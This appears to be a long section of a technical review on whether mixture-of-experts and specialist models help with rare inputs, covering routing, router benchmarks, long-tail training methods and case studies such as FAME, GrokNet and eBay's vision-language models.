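In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found little division of experts by subject. They sorted the questions of a multiple-choice exam into nine subject areas and listed the experts with the highest average weights in each. In all three models they tested, the lists for different areas overlapped by about 0.87 on average, where 1 means identical lists. Two lists of eight experts that share seven would score 0.78. In the layers they singled out, a core of two to five experts received up to 70% of the router's weight. Common words such as "which" and "suppose" went to this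 core, while specialised terms were spread over many other experts.

They also switched off the core experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. The core matters, but they did not compare this with switching off other experts. The overlap figure may be too high, because by default they recorded the router's weights only at the last token of each question. In a multiple-choice exam, that token may be much the same for every subject.

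Other work suggests that experts do specialise, but in topics too narrow to count as subjects. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for the 20 features of a text that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then grouped these features by meaning. An expert devoted to one subject would have all 20 in one group, while a random selection would cover about 17 groups. The averages were 11.3 groups for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, so a typical expert handles many small, loosely related topics.

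Lasy and colleagues give two reasons for this. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. The penalty for uneven use may also force a text on one subject to spread over many experts, especially if each training step contains only a few texts.

Herbst and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that experts perform specific tasks. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which an expert had its greatest effect and asked it to describe the expert's role. A second language model could usually use the description to identify which new passages belonged to that expert. One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, and another completed the endings of chemical names. A few had very narrow subjects, such as the administrative geography of Iran or the rules of role-playing games. The two studies may be compatible,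 since an expert could have one main use and many minor ones that don't appear in the 20 passages where it has the greatest effect.

The most detailed account examines individual neurons, the small units inside each expert. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, gave each neuron a score for its importance to a subject:

$$I=\lVert w\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t\big(p(t)\,a(t)\big)^2}$$

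For each token $t$ in texts on that subject, $p(t)$ is the router's weight on the neuron's expert and $a(t)$ is the neuron's activation. The length of the vector $w$ measures how strongly the neuron affects the layer's output. In six models, two samples of the same kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, shared 58–74% of their most important 6.25% of neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, and random selections would share about 6%.

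The neurons that are important for a subject are spread unevenly over many experts, most of which serve several subjects. The router more often selects the experts that hold more than an even share of a subject's neurons. This explains how one study can find signs of subject experts and another can find none. The important neurons also depend on the format of the sample. Multiple-choice and free-text samples on the same subject shared only 35% of their important neurons on average, so a specialist trained on exam questions might not help much with ordinary conversation.

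How widely a router spreads its weight across experts can depend more on the type of data than on the subject. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) compared medical, mathematical and satellite material in three models that handle images and text. The router concentrated its weight on fewer experts for text than for images, and the concentration differed little between subjects. However, two subjects can have equally concentrated weights and still use different experts.

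The experts that the router seldom chooses may be especially important for rare inputs. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, removed the least-used quarter of experts and saw performance fall by more than 10%. Rarely used experts also learn slowly, because an expert chosen for a share $p$ of tokens receives only about $pT$ updates in $T$ training steps. Rare categories have little influence on an ordinary model for a similar reason. He and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping a few experts active for every token during further training, so that all inputs shared part of the model. This gave average gains of at least 2.5% over the best earlier methods.

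Expert layers might also reduce the overlap between stored concepts, which Smith and colleagues suspect causes models to lose rare facts. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found less overlap in small artificial models when the same number of parameters was divided among more experts. But these models reconstructed their inputs less accurately than an undivided network, and came close to its accuracy only as the number of experts grew.

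Developers can also design expert layers for rare inputs. *PA-Net* (Xiao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a rainfall forecaster for data in which more than 80% of observations are dry and fewer than 0.1% are heavy rain. The system uses more experts where an early estimate shows more rain, rather than reserving one expert for heavy rain. The paper reports the largest improvements for heavy rain and rainstorms. However, a storm missing from the early estimate may get too few experts.

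### A general network and specialists for rare medical findings

A medical imaging system from September 2026 combines a complete general network with complete specialist networks. Kaiser, Braunmiller and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Generalist-Specialist Mixture-of-Experts for Rare Pathology Detection in Multimodal Imaging*. They used 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images with 165 possible labels. They divided the data by scan type, so each specialist covers many common and rare findings. The MRI specialist alone has 116 labels.

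The general network was trained first, on all the data. Each specialist started as a copy of it and was then trained on one type of scan. At run time, a small router identifies the scan type with more than 99.9% accuracy. The system joins the general network's output to that of the matching specialist, and an output layer specific to that scan type makes the prediction. During joint training, a penalty discourages the general network and the specialist from producing the same information.

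Without the general network, the specialists scored slightly higher than an ordinary network on ultrasound and lung CT scans, but lower in all eight groups of MRI scans. They didn't improve any of the 20% of labels with the lowest scores. For one pituitary condition, F1 (which ranges from 0 to 1) fell from 0.73 to zero. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that recognising rare MRI findings depends on knowledge learned from other types of scan, which the specialists partly lost when they were trained on MRI alone.

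The combined system had an overall correlation score of 0.770, compared with 0.764 for the specialists alone and 0.756 for a single network with the same total number of parameters. Without the penalty for duplicate information, the combined system scored 0.765, almost the same as the specialists alone. The combined system uses 16.4 million parameters for each image, while the single network uses all 35 million.

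The gains on rare findings were much larger. Kaiser and colleagues report that the system detected six rare conditions on which all the other models scored zero, even single networks trained with two standard corrections for rare classes. The table gives some of the largest changes in F1, each measured against the best other model for that label.

| Finding | Training images | Test images | Change in F1 |
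|---|---|---|---|
| Lisfranc injury (foot MRI) | 37 | 8 | +0.60 |
| Spring ligament (foot MRI) | 83 | 5 | +0.56 |
| Coalition (foot MRI) | 50 | 4 | +0.56 |
| Haematoma (foot MRI) | 165 | 29 | +0.55 |
| Extensor problem (foot MRI) | 536 | 83 | +0.44 |
| Renal lesion (abdominal MRI) | 1,627 | 234 | −0.10 |
| Normal abdominal CT | 57,432 | 6,689 | −0.11 |

The top three rows are the most striking but least reliable. With four test images, a model that finds one of them and raises no false alarms scores 0.40. The paper is also inconsistent about two of these conditions. Its table lists every other model at zero on them, but its text reports that an ordinary network scored 0.40 for coalition and 0.32 for the spring ligament. The gains for haematomas and extensor problems are better evidence because they are based on 29 and 83 test images and varied little over nine runs.

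The losses in the last two rows affect far more images. A hospital would have to decide whether finding more rare injuries is worth more mistakes on normal abdominal scans, although another model might be more accurate on those scans.

The experiment also does not show how much of the gain comes from specialisation. The system joins two networks, and combining networks often improves accuracy even when neither is a specialist. Kaiser and colleagues compared it with single networks and with specialists alone, but not with two general networks joined in the same way.

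## Sending each input to the right model

Routing was easy in the medical imaging system because ultrasound images look nothing like CT scans. Routing for a rare slice is harder because the router has to pick out a few inputs from many others, and even small errors can cancel out the specialist's benefit, as in the earlier example of a 1% slice.

### Rules, classifiers and soft weights

A fixed rule assigns inputs by a property that the system can read directly, such as the size of a loan or the country a request comes from. The rule takes almost no time to run, but it works only if that property defines the slice. For example, a rule can select every loan above a certain amount, but it can't select every image of a cyclist at night, because the system can't read that directly from the input.

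A trained classifier can learn to recognise slices that nobody can define precisely. To train it, the team needs labelled examples from inside and outside the slice. The classifier processes every input at run time, so it is usually much smaller than the models it chooses between. It gives each input a score, and the team sets the threshold above which an input goes to the specialised model.

One of the simplest trained routers, k-nearest neighbours (kNN), finds the past inputs most similar to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) found that kNN matched or beat more complex routers at choosing among language models. It also estimated that one processor core could index a million past queries in under five minutes, so updating such a router takes little computation.

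Soft weighting runs several specialists and combines their outputs, as in the 1991 mixture of experts. A poor weight does less damage than choosing the wrong model, because the other specialists still contribute to the result. Soft weighting needs more computation than running one model, and the outputs have to be comparable. A system can average two models' probabilities for the same list of diseases, but not a probability of fracture with a probability of pneumonia.

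### Why rare slices need very few false alarms

Suppose 1,000 of a million inputs belong to a slice. A router sends 95% of them to the specialist (its recall), along with 1% of all other inputs (its false-alarm rate). The specialist receives 950 inputs from its slice and 9,990 from outside it, so it was not built for 91% of its inputs.

Suppose the general model gets 30% of the slice's inputs and 1% of other inputs wrong, while the specialist gets 5% and 20% wrong. Sending the specialist 950 inputs from the slice avoids about 238 errors (950 × 0.25), but sending it 9,990 other inputs adds about 1,898 (9,990 × 0.19). The system's total errors rise from 10,290 to about 11,950.

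In general, if the slice makes up a share $\pi$ of inputs, the router has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and the specialist's error rate is lower by $g$ inside the slice and higher by $h$ outside it, the specialist reduces total errors only when

$$f<\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{r\,g}{h}$$

Here the limit is about 0.125%, an eighth of the router's actual rate. Perfect recall on the 1,000 inputs would avoid only 12 or 13 more errors, so the team would do better to raise the threshold. If that lowered recall to 60% and false alarms to 0.05%, the specialist would avoid 150 errors and add about 95.

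A second, slower check on the 10,940 flagged inputs could also work. If it kept 95% of the slice's inputs and 5% of the rest, the specialist would avoid about 226 errors and add about 95. These estimates assume the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both were trained on the same data.

The result also depends on how much harm each error does. The original router is worth using if an error inside the slice does more than eight times as much harm as one outside it. A missed cancer might do that much more harm, but a misfiled support email probably wouldn't.

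The requirement is also looser if the specialist stays competent outside its slice. If it got 2% of outside inputs wrong instead of 20%, it would add only about 100 errors, and the system would make about 138 fewer errors overall. The system would break even if the specialist got about 3.4% of outside inputs wrong. This is a reason to start a specialist as a copy of the general model and to keep some ordinary examples in its training data, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean did.

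Soft weighting doesn't avoid the problem. Only about 9% of the flagged inputs belong to the slice, so a router with no other information would give the specialist about 9% of the weight on each flagged input. That would protect the common inputs, but the specialist would have little influence on the 950 inputs it was built for.

### A router trained on types of failure

*FAME* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for a less rare target. FAME flags individual messages that report a fault among the millions that large computer systems log each day. In the main test, on logs from an IBM supercomputer, about 6.5% of messages were anomalous.

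FAME first sorts messages into templates, grouping those that are identical apart from details such as numbers. It needs labels for at most 100 messages per template. This came to 53,287 labels, 1/76 of the number needed to label the whole training period. A language model then groups the templates into failure domains, such as memory errors and network faults, and is not used after that.

The router consists of two small classifiers. A gate predicts whether a message belongs to any failure domain, and a selector predicts which one. Both learn from the domain labels, and the specialists are trained afterwards with the router fixed. In the mixtures described earlier, the router and specialists are instead trained together.

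In five of the nine domains, every labelled message was anomalous. FAME gives these domains no specialist and flags every message the router sends to them. Wang, Huang and colleagues go too far when they argue that, because anomalies are rare overall, a long run of anomalous labels almost certainly means the template has no normal messages. If 1% of a template's messages were normal, 100 randomly chosen labels would still all be anomalous 37% of the time. The labels do show that anomalies dominate the template, which may be enough if a few false alarms are acceptable.

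FAME's precision and recall were both about 98%, for an F1 of 98.2. Without the gate, recall fell to 87% because the system sent more anomalies to the normal category. Single networks without routing reached an F1 of at most 38 when thresholds were set the same way, and at most 85 under a looser method. Large general language models came much closer. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 96.9 after seeing examples of anomalies, but running it on the test set would have cost an estimated $3,349, compared with about $10 to set up and run FAME.

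These results are the best of five runs. On a second set of logs, a simple method that used only the template scored perfectly, so those logs provide little evidence about the value of routing.

### Knowing the mix is not enough

A company may know that 90% of a customer's requests are about code and 10% are about letters. *From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (Salehi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) shows that knowing these proportions is not enough to make specialised models worthwhile.

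In their federated setting, each client adapts a shared model with a small set of weights, and $\theta_m$ is the ideal set for task $m$. If a share $\alpha_m$ of a client's data comes from task $m$, the best single set of weights for that client is the average

$$\theta^*=\sum_m\alpha_m\theta_m$$

A router combines the specialists as

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_m p_m(x)\,\theta_m\,\phi(x)$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the shared model's output, $\phi(x)$ is its description of the input and $p_m(x)$ is the weight on specialist $m$. If the router knows only the client's overall mix, it sets every $p_m(x)$ to $\alpha_m$, and the result is exactly the single model $\theta^*$. Any gain has to come from weights that change with the input.

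Suppose $\phi(x)$ is a single number with an average square of 1, and the ideal weight is 0 for a common task and 2 for a rare one. For a client whose inputs are 90% common and 10% rare, the best single weight is 0.2. Its extra squared error is 0.04 on the common task and 3.24 on the rare one, or 0.36 on average. Perfect routing would remove all of this extra error, 90% of which comes from the rare task.

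The averaging result is exact for squared error when the tasks' inputs have similar statistics, and approximate for other common losses. Salehi and colleagues also prove that a router can't specialise fully if it has to use all specialists equally. For the 90:10 client, equal use would put at least 40% of the weight on the wrong specialist for at least one task. Many mixtures of experts penalise uneven use, which pushes their routers towards equal use.

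A system called FedSEE reconstructs a specialist for each task by searching for the combination of clients' adapters that does best on a small public set of labelled examples. On six language tasks divided unevenly among ten clients, its average accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 79.8% for the best of six other methods. For the worst-served quarter of clients, the figures were 72.8% and 69.1%.

In a second experiment with a smaller model, FedSEE lost its advantage when every client had a nearly even mix of tasks. One averaged adapter for all clients did as well, although perfect routing should help most when mixes are even. Specialists trained on all clients' pooled data scored about 6 points higher. FedSEE probably couldn't reconstruct good specialists in this setting, because its method works best when each task has at least one client whose data comes mostly from that task.

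### Routers that choose among language models

Many companies now use routers to choose among complete language models, often to save money by sending easy queries to cheap ones. These routers have been tested more systematically than most others, and the results are discouraging.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on 21 datasets and 33 models. In one part of the test, five routers chose among 20 small models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average accuracies.

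| How the system picks a model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 48.8% |
| Worst of the five routers | 61.3% |
| Always the best single model | 68.0% |
| Best of the five routers | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A correct model for each query if there is one, chosen in hindsight | 91.6% |

The best router gained about 4 points over always using the best single model, and one router lost nearly 7. Picking one model per dataset would have done slightly better than any router, which suggests that the routers mostly learned to distinguish types of task, such as mathematics and code.

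The last row, often called the oracle, makes the possible gain look larger than it is. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much luck matters by running nine models ten times on each query and taking the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck that varies from run to run explains little of the gap, though this test doesn't remove lucky guesses that a model repeats every time.

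Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best router scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, depending on the benchmark, and the top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. Simple kNN was among the leaders throughout. Eight routers improved by an average of 1.24 points when they were given larger networks and trained more thoroughly on about 13 times as many queries. That brought them level with a kNN router that had the same extra data and a larger network.

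Most of the remaining gap comes from queries that few models can answer, where a specialist would be most useful. These queries made up 9–43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53–81% of the gap. Similarly, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that two of the best routers picked a correct model less than a quarter of the time on queries that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. The routers tend to pick the strongest model overall, even when it is wrong and a weaker model is right.

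Commercial routers have done no better. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions. It compared each router with a baseline that chose at random between a cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and an expensive one, Claude Opus 5, in proportions set so that the baseline cost the same as the router. No router beat the baseline. They fell short by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and only the smallest shortfall was within the margin of error.

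One reason is that the routers paid little attention to how hard a query was. Wang, White and colleagues model the chance that a model answers correctly as $\sigma(\theta-d)$, where $\theta$ is its ability, $d$ is the query's difficulty and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function. The gain from using a strong model in place of a weak one is then

$$\sigma(\theta_1-d)-\sigma(\theta_2-d)$$

If two models have abilities of 2 and 0, the stronger one is 46 percentage points more likely to answer a query of difficulty 1 correctly, but only 4 points more likely at difficulty 5, because both will probably fail. A router designed to maximise correct answers per dollar therefore gains little by sending the hardest queries to the stronger model.

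The other reason is that the models hardly specialise. Each model's overall ability and each query's difficulty were enough to predict most results, and allowing for up to eight kinds of speciality improved the predictions only slightly. The cheap model was also only 1.6 points less accurate than the expensive one at 4% of its cost, so there was little to gain from routing. Wang, White and colleagues built a router that did respond to difficulty, but it was no more accurate than the random baseline either.

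*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) is more favourable to routing, at least by a fixed rule. Lee gave 294 questions to 14 models twice and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. The best single model got 245 right. A fixed table that assigned a model to each combination of task type and language got 262 right and cost $3.33 per run instead of $7.69. Choosing one model per task type recovered 21 of the 29 questions that the best model missed but another model answered. Adding language recovered two more, leaving only six for a more sophisticated router to find.

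However, Lee built and scored the table on the same questions, so some of its choices probably fit noise in the data. About 5% of individual results changed between two identical runs. Wang, White and colleagues chose a model for each data source using one set of questions and tested the choices on another. When they charged every answer at its model's average price, these choices were no more accurate than choosing models at random for the same cost.

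Companies have had mixed results with routers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with one in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company soon had to fix buggy routing. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan. Cloudflare released a router in October 2026 that scores each request on qualities such as complexity and stakes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the router's success rate on Cloudflare's own benchmark was ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost. A customer would need to compare the router with a random mix of models at the same price to judge whether its choices helped.

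These tests don't rule out specialists for rare slices, because nearly all of the models in them were generalists. A model trained on one kind of fraud might differ from a general model far more than Gemini differs from Claude. But the tests do show how hard it is to predict from a query alone which model will answer it correctly. Lu and colleagues suggest letting a model start on the answer and then routing the query based on what it produces, which would take more time and computation.

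### Inputs that fit no slice

A classifier that has learned five slices will assign every input to one of them, however strange, unless it can reject inputs. One way to do this is novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, for example because their embeddings are far from all known examples. Novelty detection can miss a rare combination of familiar features, such as a police officer directing traffic who is briefly hidden from view.

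Another approach is abstention, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Wang, White and colleagues found that difficulty was especially hard to predict for queries from unfamiliar sources, and that ten times as much training data didn't help. They suspect that a query doesn't contain enough information about how hard it is.

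Routers also get worse on unfamiliar inputs. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that a router trained on science and engineering questions lost only 0.74 points of accuracy on the humanities and social sciences, but lost 11.43 points when the researchers left a very hard exam out of its training data. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that few routing methods have been tested this way. It also describes routers that chose a model by the category of the request, and as a result sent weaker, less safe models the prompts that tried to bypass safety rules. Sending unusual inputs to the cheapest model by default can therefore be dangerous.

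The system needs a fallback for the inputs it flags. Novelty detectors have the same base-rate problem as other routers. If one input in 1,000 is truly new, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 10,940 out of a million, and 91% of those are ordinary. The general model handles ordinary inputs well, so sending them there does little harm. If people instead spent two minutes on each flagged input, the work would take about 365 hours. Handing inputs to people is therefore practical only for a small share of inputs or where errors would be very serious, and it can remove most of the value of automation, as the mortgage startup found.

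If the gate's score for a message is below 0.5, FAME sends the message to a general detector, trained on anomalies from every domain, instead of a specialist. In one case the gate gave an unfamiliar fault a score of 0.48, and the general detector detected it.

About 80% of the anomalies in the test came from templates that had not appeared during set-up, and FAME caught 97.7% of them. Only about seven of these anomalies (0.02%) went to the fallback. The router sent the rest to the nearest known failure domain, usually one where FAME flags every message. This works when new faults resemble old ones, but the test gives little evidence of how the fallback would handle a fault unlike any seen before. The published figures imply that nearly all of the roughly 860 anomalies FAME missed came from new templates.

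FAME can't detect when its failure domains have gone out of date. After a major change, such as a software upgrade that introduces new kinds of fault, a person has to notice this and repeat the whole set-up.

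## The alternative: one general model

A single general model needs no router, so it can't lose accuracy by sending an input to the wrong specialist. Whether it can match specialists on rare inputs depends on how much those inputs gain from sharing a network with common ones, and on how well developers can stop the common ones from dominating training.

### What rare inputs gain from shared training

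A network that has learned from thousands of dog photographs can already detect fur, eyes and legs, so it only has to learn what sets pandas apart from the panda photographs. In the earlier regression example, a shared model that supplied 45 of the 50 parameters would cut the number of examples needed for the same estimation error from 200 to about 20. *SimLTD* (2024) applies this idea to object detection. It trains a model on common classes, then transfers what the model has learned to rare ones, using unlabelled images in both stages. The specialised medical models that Kaiser and colleagues tested on MRI scans show what a model can lose without such sharing.

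Pretraining on more general data also seems to help with specialised tasks. In *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale*, Nulli, Orshulevich and colleagues (2026) built several models for eBay by joining an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, to a language model. They gave each combination the same further training, including about 4 million product examples, and then asked it for products' attributes.

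The system scored 37.7 with the general model Llama 3.1 8B, 44.4 with a version of Llama adapted to e-commerce, and 42.4 with a language model developed from scratch for e-commerce. With Qwen3 8B, a newer general model, it scored 56.2. Nulli and colleagues attribute the higher score to Qwen3's much larger training set, although the models differ in other ways.

The system gained less from more parameters than from better pretraining. Qwen3 4B, half the size, scored 54.6. This result only partly supports the usual claim that larger pretrained models need fewer examples of each rare category. Size did help models recall academic references in the tests by Smith and colleagues.

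### Giving rare examples more weight

Resampling changes how often a model sees each group during training. In Waterbirds, repeating each of the 56 images of water birds on land about 62 times gives them as much influence as the 3,498 images of land birds on land. But repetition adds no new images, so a large network may memorise the 56. It also made results worse for the rarest requests in the Alexa experiment. A team can instead discard common examples, but keeping 56 images from each of the four Waterbirds groups would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images.

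Logit adjustment leaves the data alone and corrects the model's scores. A classifier gives each class $y$ a score $f_y(x)$, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If class $y$ makes up a share $\pi_y$ of the training data, the adjusted prediction is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\big[f_y(x)-\tau\log\pi_y\big]$$

The setting $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. At zero it has no effect, and at one it removes the class frequency, the last factor in the version of Bayes' theorem that Tang and colleagues use. Suppose dogs make up 95% of the training images and pandas 5%, and a model gives a blurred photograph an 80% chance of showing a dog and a 20% chance of showing a panda. With $\tau=1$, the correction divides each probability by the class's share of the training images, which gives 0.84 for the dog and 4 for the panda, so the prediction changes to panda.

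Developers can also build the correction into training by adding $\tau\log\pi_y$ to each score inside the loss:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{f_y(x)+\tau\log\pi_y}}{\sum_{k}e^{f_k(x)+\tau\log\pi_k}}$$

The extra term lowers the scores of rare classes during training, so the network has to learn a higher $f_y(x)$ for them. At run time the system uses $f_y(x)$ without the extra term.

If dogs are as common in deployment as in training, photographs like the blurred one show a dog 80% of the time, so the correction is usually wrong to call them pandas. With $\tau=1$, the system labels a photograph a panda whenever the original probability of a panda is above 5%. That makes sense if missing a panda does at least 19 times as much harm as missing a dog, or if pandas will be as common as dogs in deployment. Otherwise a smaller $\tau$ is better. The formula also uses only the frequency of whole classes, so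 it doesn't help with a rare subgroup such as brown doves.

Training for the worst-performing group can help with subgroups. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. A common way to do this is to give each group a weight $q_g$. After each step, the weight is multiplied by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ is a step size, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 1.2, then with $\eta=1$ the weights become 25% and 75%. The next step therefore concentrates on the second group, however few examples it has.

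This objective depends only on the group with the highest loss. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on common inputs and 0.9 on rare ones, while another has a loss of 0.8 on both. The second model ranks better under this objective, even though its average loss is 0.80 instead of 0.14 if 5% of inputs are rare. A group with many wrong labels can also dominate training, because no model can reduce the loss on that group much.

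The objective also has no errors left to correct once a large network fits every training example, even if the network still misclassifies new images of water birds on land. Developers can prevent this with strong regularisation or early stopping. But both limit memorisation, which rare subgroups need according to Feldman's theory.

The method also requires a group label for every training example, although a tool such as CAPRA can estimate some of the missing ones.

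### Adding examples and labels

Unlike reweighting, targeted collection can supply information that the data lack, as with the images chosen using HiBug2 and the mobile traffic that Cloudflare added to its main model. The difficulty is finding the examples. *SimLTD* points out that objects rare in natural scenes may be plentiful in ImageNet, but that a field such as aerial imagery may have no equivalent collection.

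Where real examples are scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion* trains an existing model to produce a signal for inputs that are rare or unusually hard for it. An image generator then uses this signal to create more such images. The developers add these to the training set and repeat the process. The method targets the model's own weaknesses, which may not match the categories that people would list. However, image generators also learn from data, so one that has seen too few examples of a rare tumour may draw it badly, just as a classifier with too few examples fails to recognise it.

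A large general model can also label real examples for a smaller one. *Improving Item Discoverability in e-Commerce Search via Related Intent Generation* (2026) describes a shopping search system that shows rows of suggested products. Rarer queries made up about 40% of its traffic. The developers had GPT-5.1 annotate 20,000 queries, half common and half rare, with access to details such as brands and recent purchases. They then trained an adapter for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the annotations.

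The smaller model handles the more frequent of the rare queries, which raised the share of traffic with suggestions from about 60% to 80%. The remaining fifth, which includes single letters, badly misspelled words and mixtures of languages, still goes to the old search system. These figures measure coverage, not the quality of the suggestions. The design combines the two approaches by putting a general model's knowledge into a specialist for rare queries.

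Labels can also indicate to a general model what kind of example it is processing. In *Treasure Hunt*, D'souza, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) added markers to a language model's training data to describe each example's characteristics and the task it came from. A user can supply a marker at run time to request a certain kind of answer. This resembles giving a shared model the slice label as an extra input, except that the model also learns to infer the markers, so users can leave them out.

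The markers raised the model's win rate on open-ended writing (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers its answer) by 5.7% on average and by more than 9.1% in underrepresented domains. On one underrepresented task, repairing faulty code, the relative gain was up to 14.1%. Since the markers add little new information about the subjects, the larger gains on rarer material suggest that the original model was weak partly because it used what it had learned poorly. D'souza and colleagues aimed to improve on prompt engineering, which can be unreliable, and their headline results don't compare the model with a separate model for each domain.

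### Retrieval and reasoning at run time

Retrieval looks up relevant documents for each query and passes them to the model. A rare fact then needs to appear only once in the collection, and the model doesn't need to have memorised it. Developers can add new facts without retraining. The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the right document or the model uses it incorrectly.

*Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026) describes a model that needs such help. The recommender predicts which item a user will choose next by generating the most likely candidates and keeping the best 50. When the researchers raised this limit to 75, the model found 66 more of the rare items that users had chosen in one Amazon product category and 63 more in another. But the number of correct rare items in its top ten fell by one in the first category and rose by one in the second, because the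 model ranked the new candidates below common items.

The researchers then looked up which rare items most often occurred together with items in each user's history. The top 50 items from this lookup included 8.2% and 9.6% of the rare items that the recommender had missed on the Amazon data, and about a quarter of those it had missed on music data from LastFM. A simple lookup can therefore find some items that a wider search with the same model doesn't help find, but it still didn't find most of the items the recommender had missed.

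Calderon and colleagues found that more reasoning before answering can also bring out rare facts that a model has stored. But this takes time, and a robotaxi approaching a flooded road has only seconds to decide. *Generative Data Mining with Longtail-Guided Diffusion* rules out this kind of method for real-time systems where safety is critical, so it puts the extra computation into training instead.

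### GrokNet

In May 2020, Facebook announced GrokNet, a model that identifies products in photographs. Most product recognition models at the time covered one type of product, such as fashion or home decor, but Facebook's users sold everything from cars to shoes. Meta's *Powered by AI* (2020) explains that engineers trained one model on seven datasets with 83 loss functions, each measuring a different kind of error. GrokNet appears to be the merged shopping model that Casado and Bornstein mention in their essay.

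The tasks did conflict. For example, tuning the model to recognise cars could make it worse at recognising patterns on clothing. The engineers also found some datasets much harder than others. They gave the hard ones large weights and most of each training batch, and the easy ones only one or two images per batch. A mixed training set can therefore need as much tuning as a set of separate models.

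Meta reported that GrokNet was twice as accurate as its previous product recognition systems. Its product-matching embeddings improved on earlier ones by 50% to 300% in relative terms. Meta also said that the combined model beat its models for single product types, which is closer to the comparison that matters here, but gave no figures.

Several other changes could explain part of the gain. The engineers used an early version of the model to label more data. An object detector found likely products in new photographs, and the system compared them with a list of known products and added close matches to the training set. Separate models could also have used these labels, and might have gained from the new mixture of sellers' own photographs and catalogue pictures.

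For home and garden listings, the share of colours and other attributes that Facebook could identify rose from 33% to 90%. But the older system worked from text, so much of the improvement may have come from using the pictures. To isolate the effect of sharing one model, Facebook would have had to train separate models with the same new data, labels and amount of computation.

### General and specialised models on the same tests

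In the more recent eBay study, Nulli and colleagues tested different language models and also compared their adapted models with general ones that had no eBay training. The table shows an adapted model and the general Qwen3-VL, both with language models of about 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Adapted to eBay | General |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes, all product categories | 56.2 | 40.5 |
| Attributes, fashion | 60.1 | 42.4 |
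| Attributes, fashion, given title and category | 68.5 | 58.2 |
| Classifying shirts and tops | 79.8 | 84.3 |
| Classifying sneakers and handbags | 81.6 | 84.6 |
| Listing all visible attributes | 68.1 | 70.9 |

The adapted model did better on the first three tests, which required an answer that matched a reference word for word. The general model did better on the next two, in which the prompt listed the possible classes, and on the last, in which the model could describe the product freely. The adapted model's advantage may therefore come partly from having learned eBay's vocabulary. That vocabulary is still useful to eBay, but a list of permitted terms in the general model's prompt might supply some of it.

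The models also used different image encoders, and the choice of encoder can matter as much as the training. When Nulli and colleagues changed only the encoder in another adapted model, its score on attributes across all categories rose from 44.4 to 53.3, while its score on shirts and tops fell from 78.9 to 71.0.

The adapted model could equally count as a general model with targeted training data. Its training included general images and questions, and it scored 82.5 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, against Qwen3-VL's 84.0. The published product scores are averages over many items, so they don't show which model did better on rare ones.

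OpenAI sells a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, alongside its general models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% on a test about how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its results, and the general GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The test data were private, so neither model is likely to have seen the answers.

This result favours the specialist, but it comes from OpenAI, which sells the model and has since released several stronger general models. A specialist may lose its lead to the next general model unless its developers keep updating it. OpenAI evidently still sees a use for a specialist, since *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced in September 2026 that the model was leaving preview and that eligible organisations worldwide would get the latest versions.

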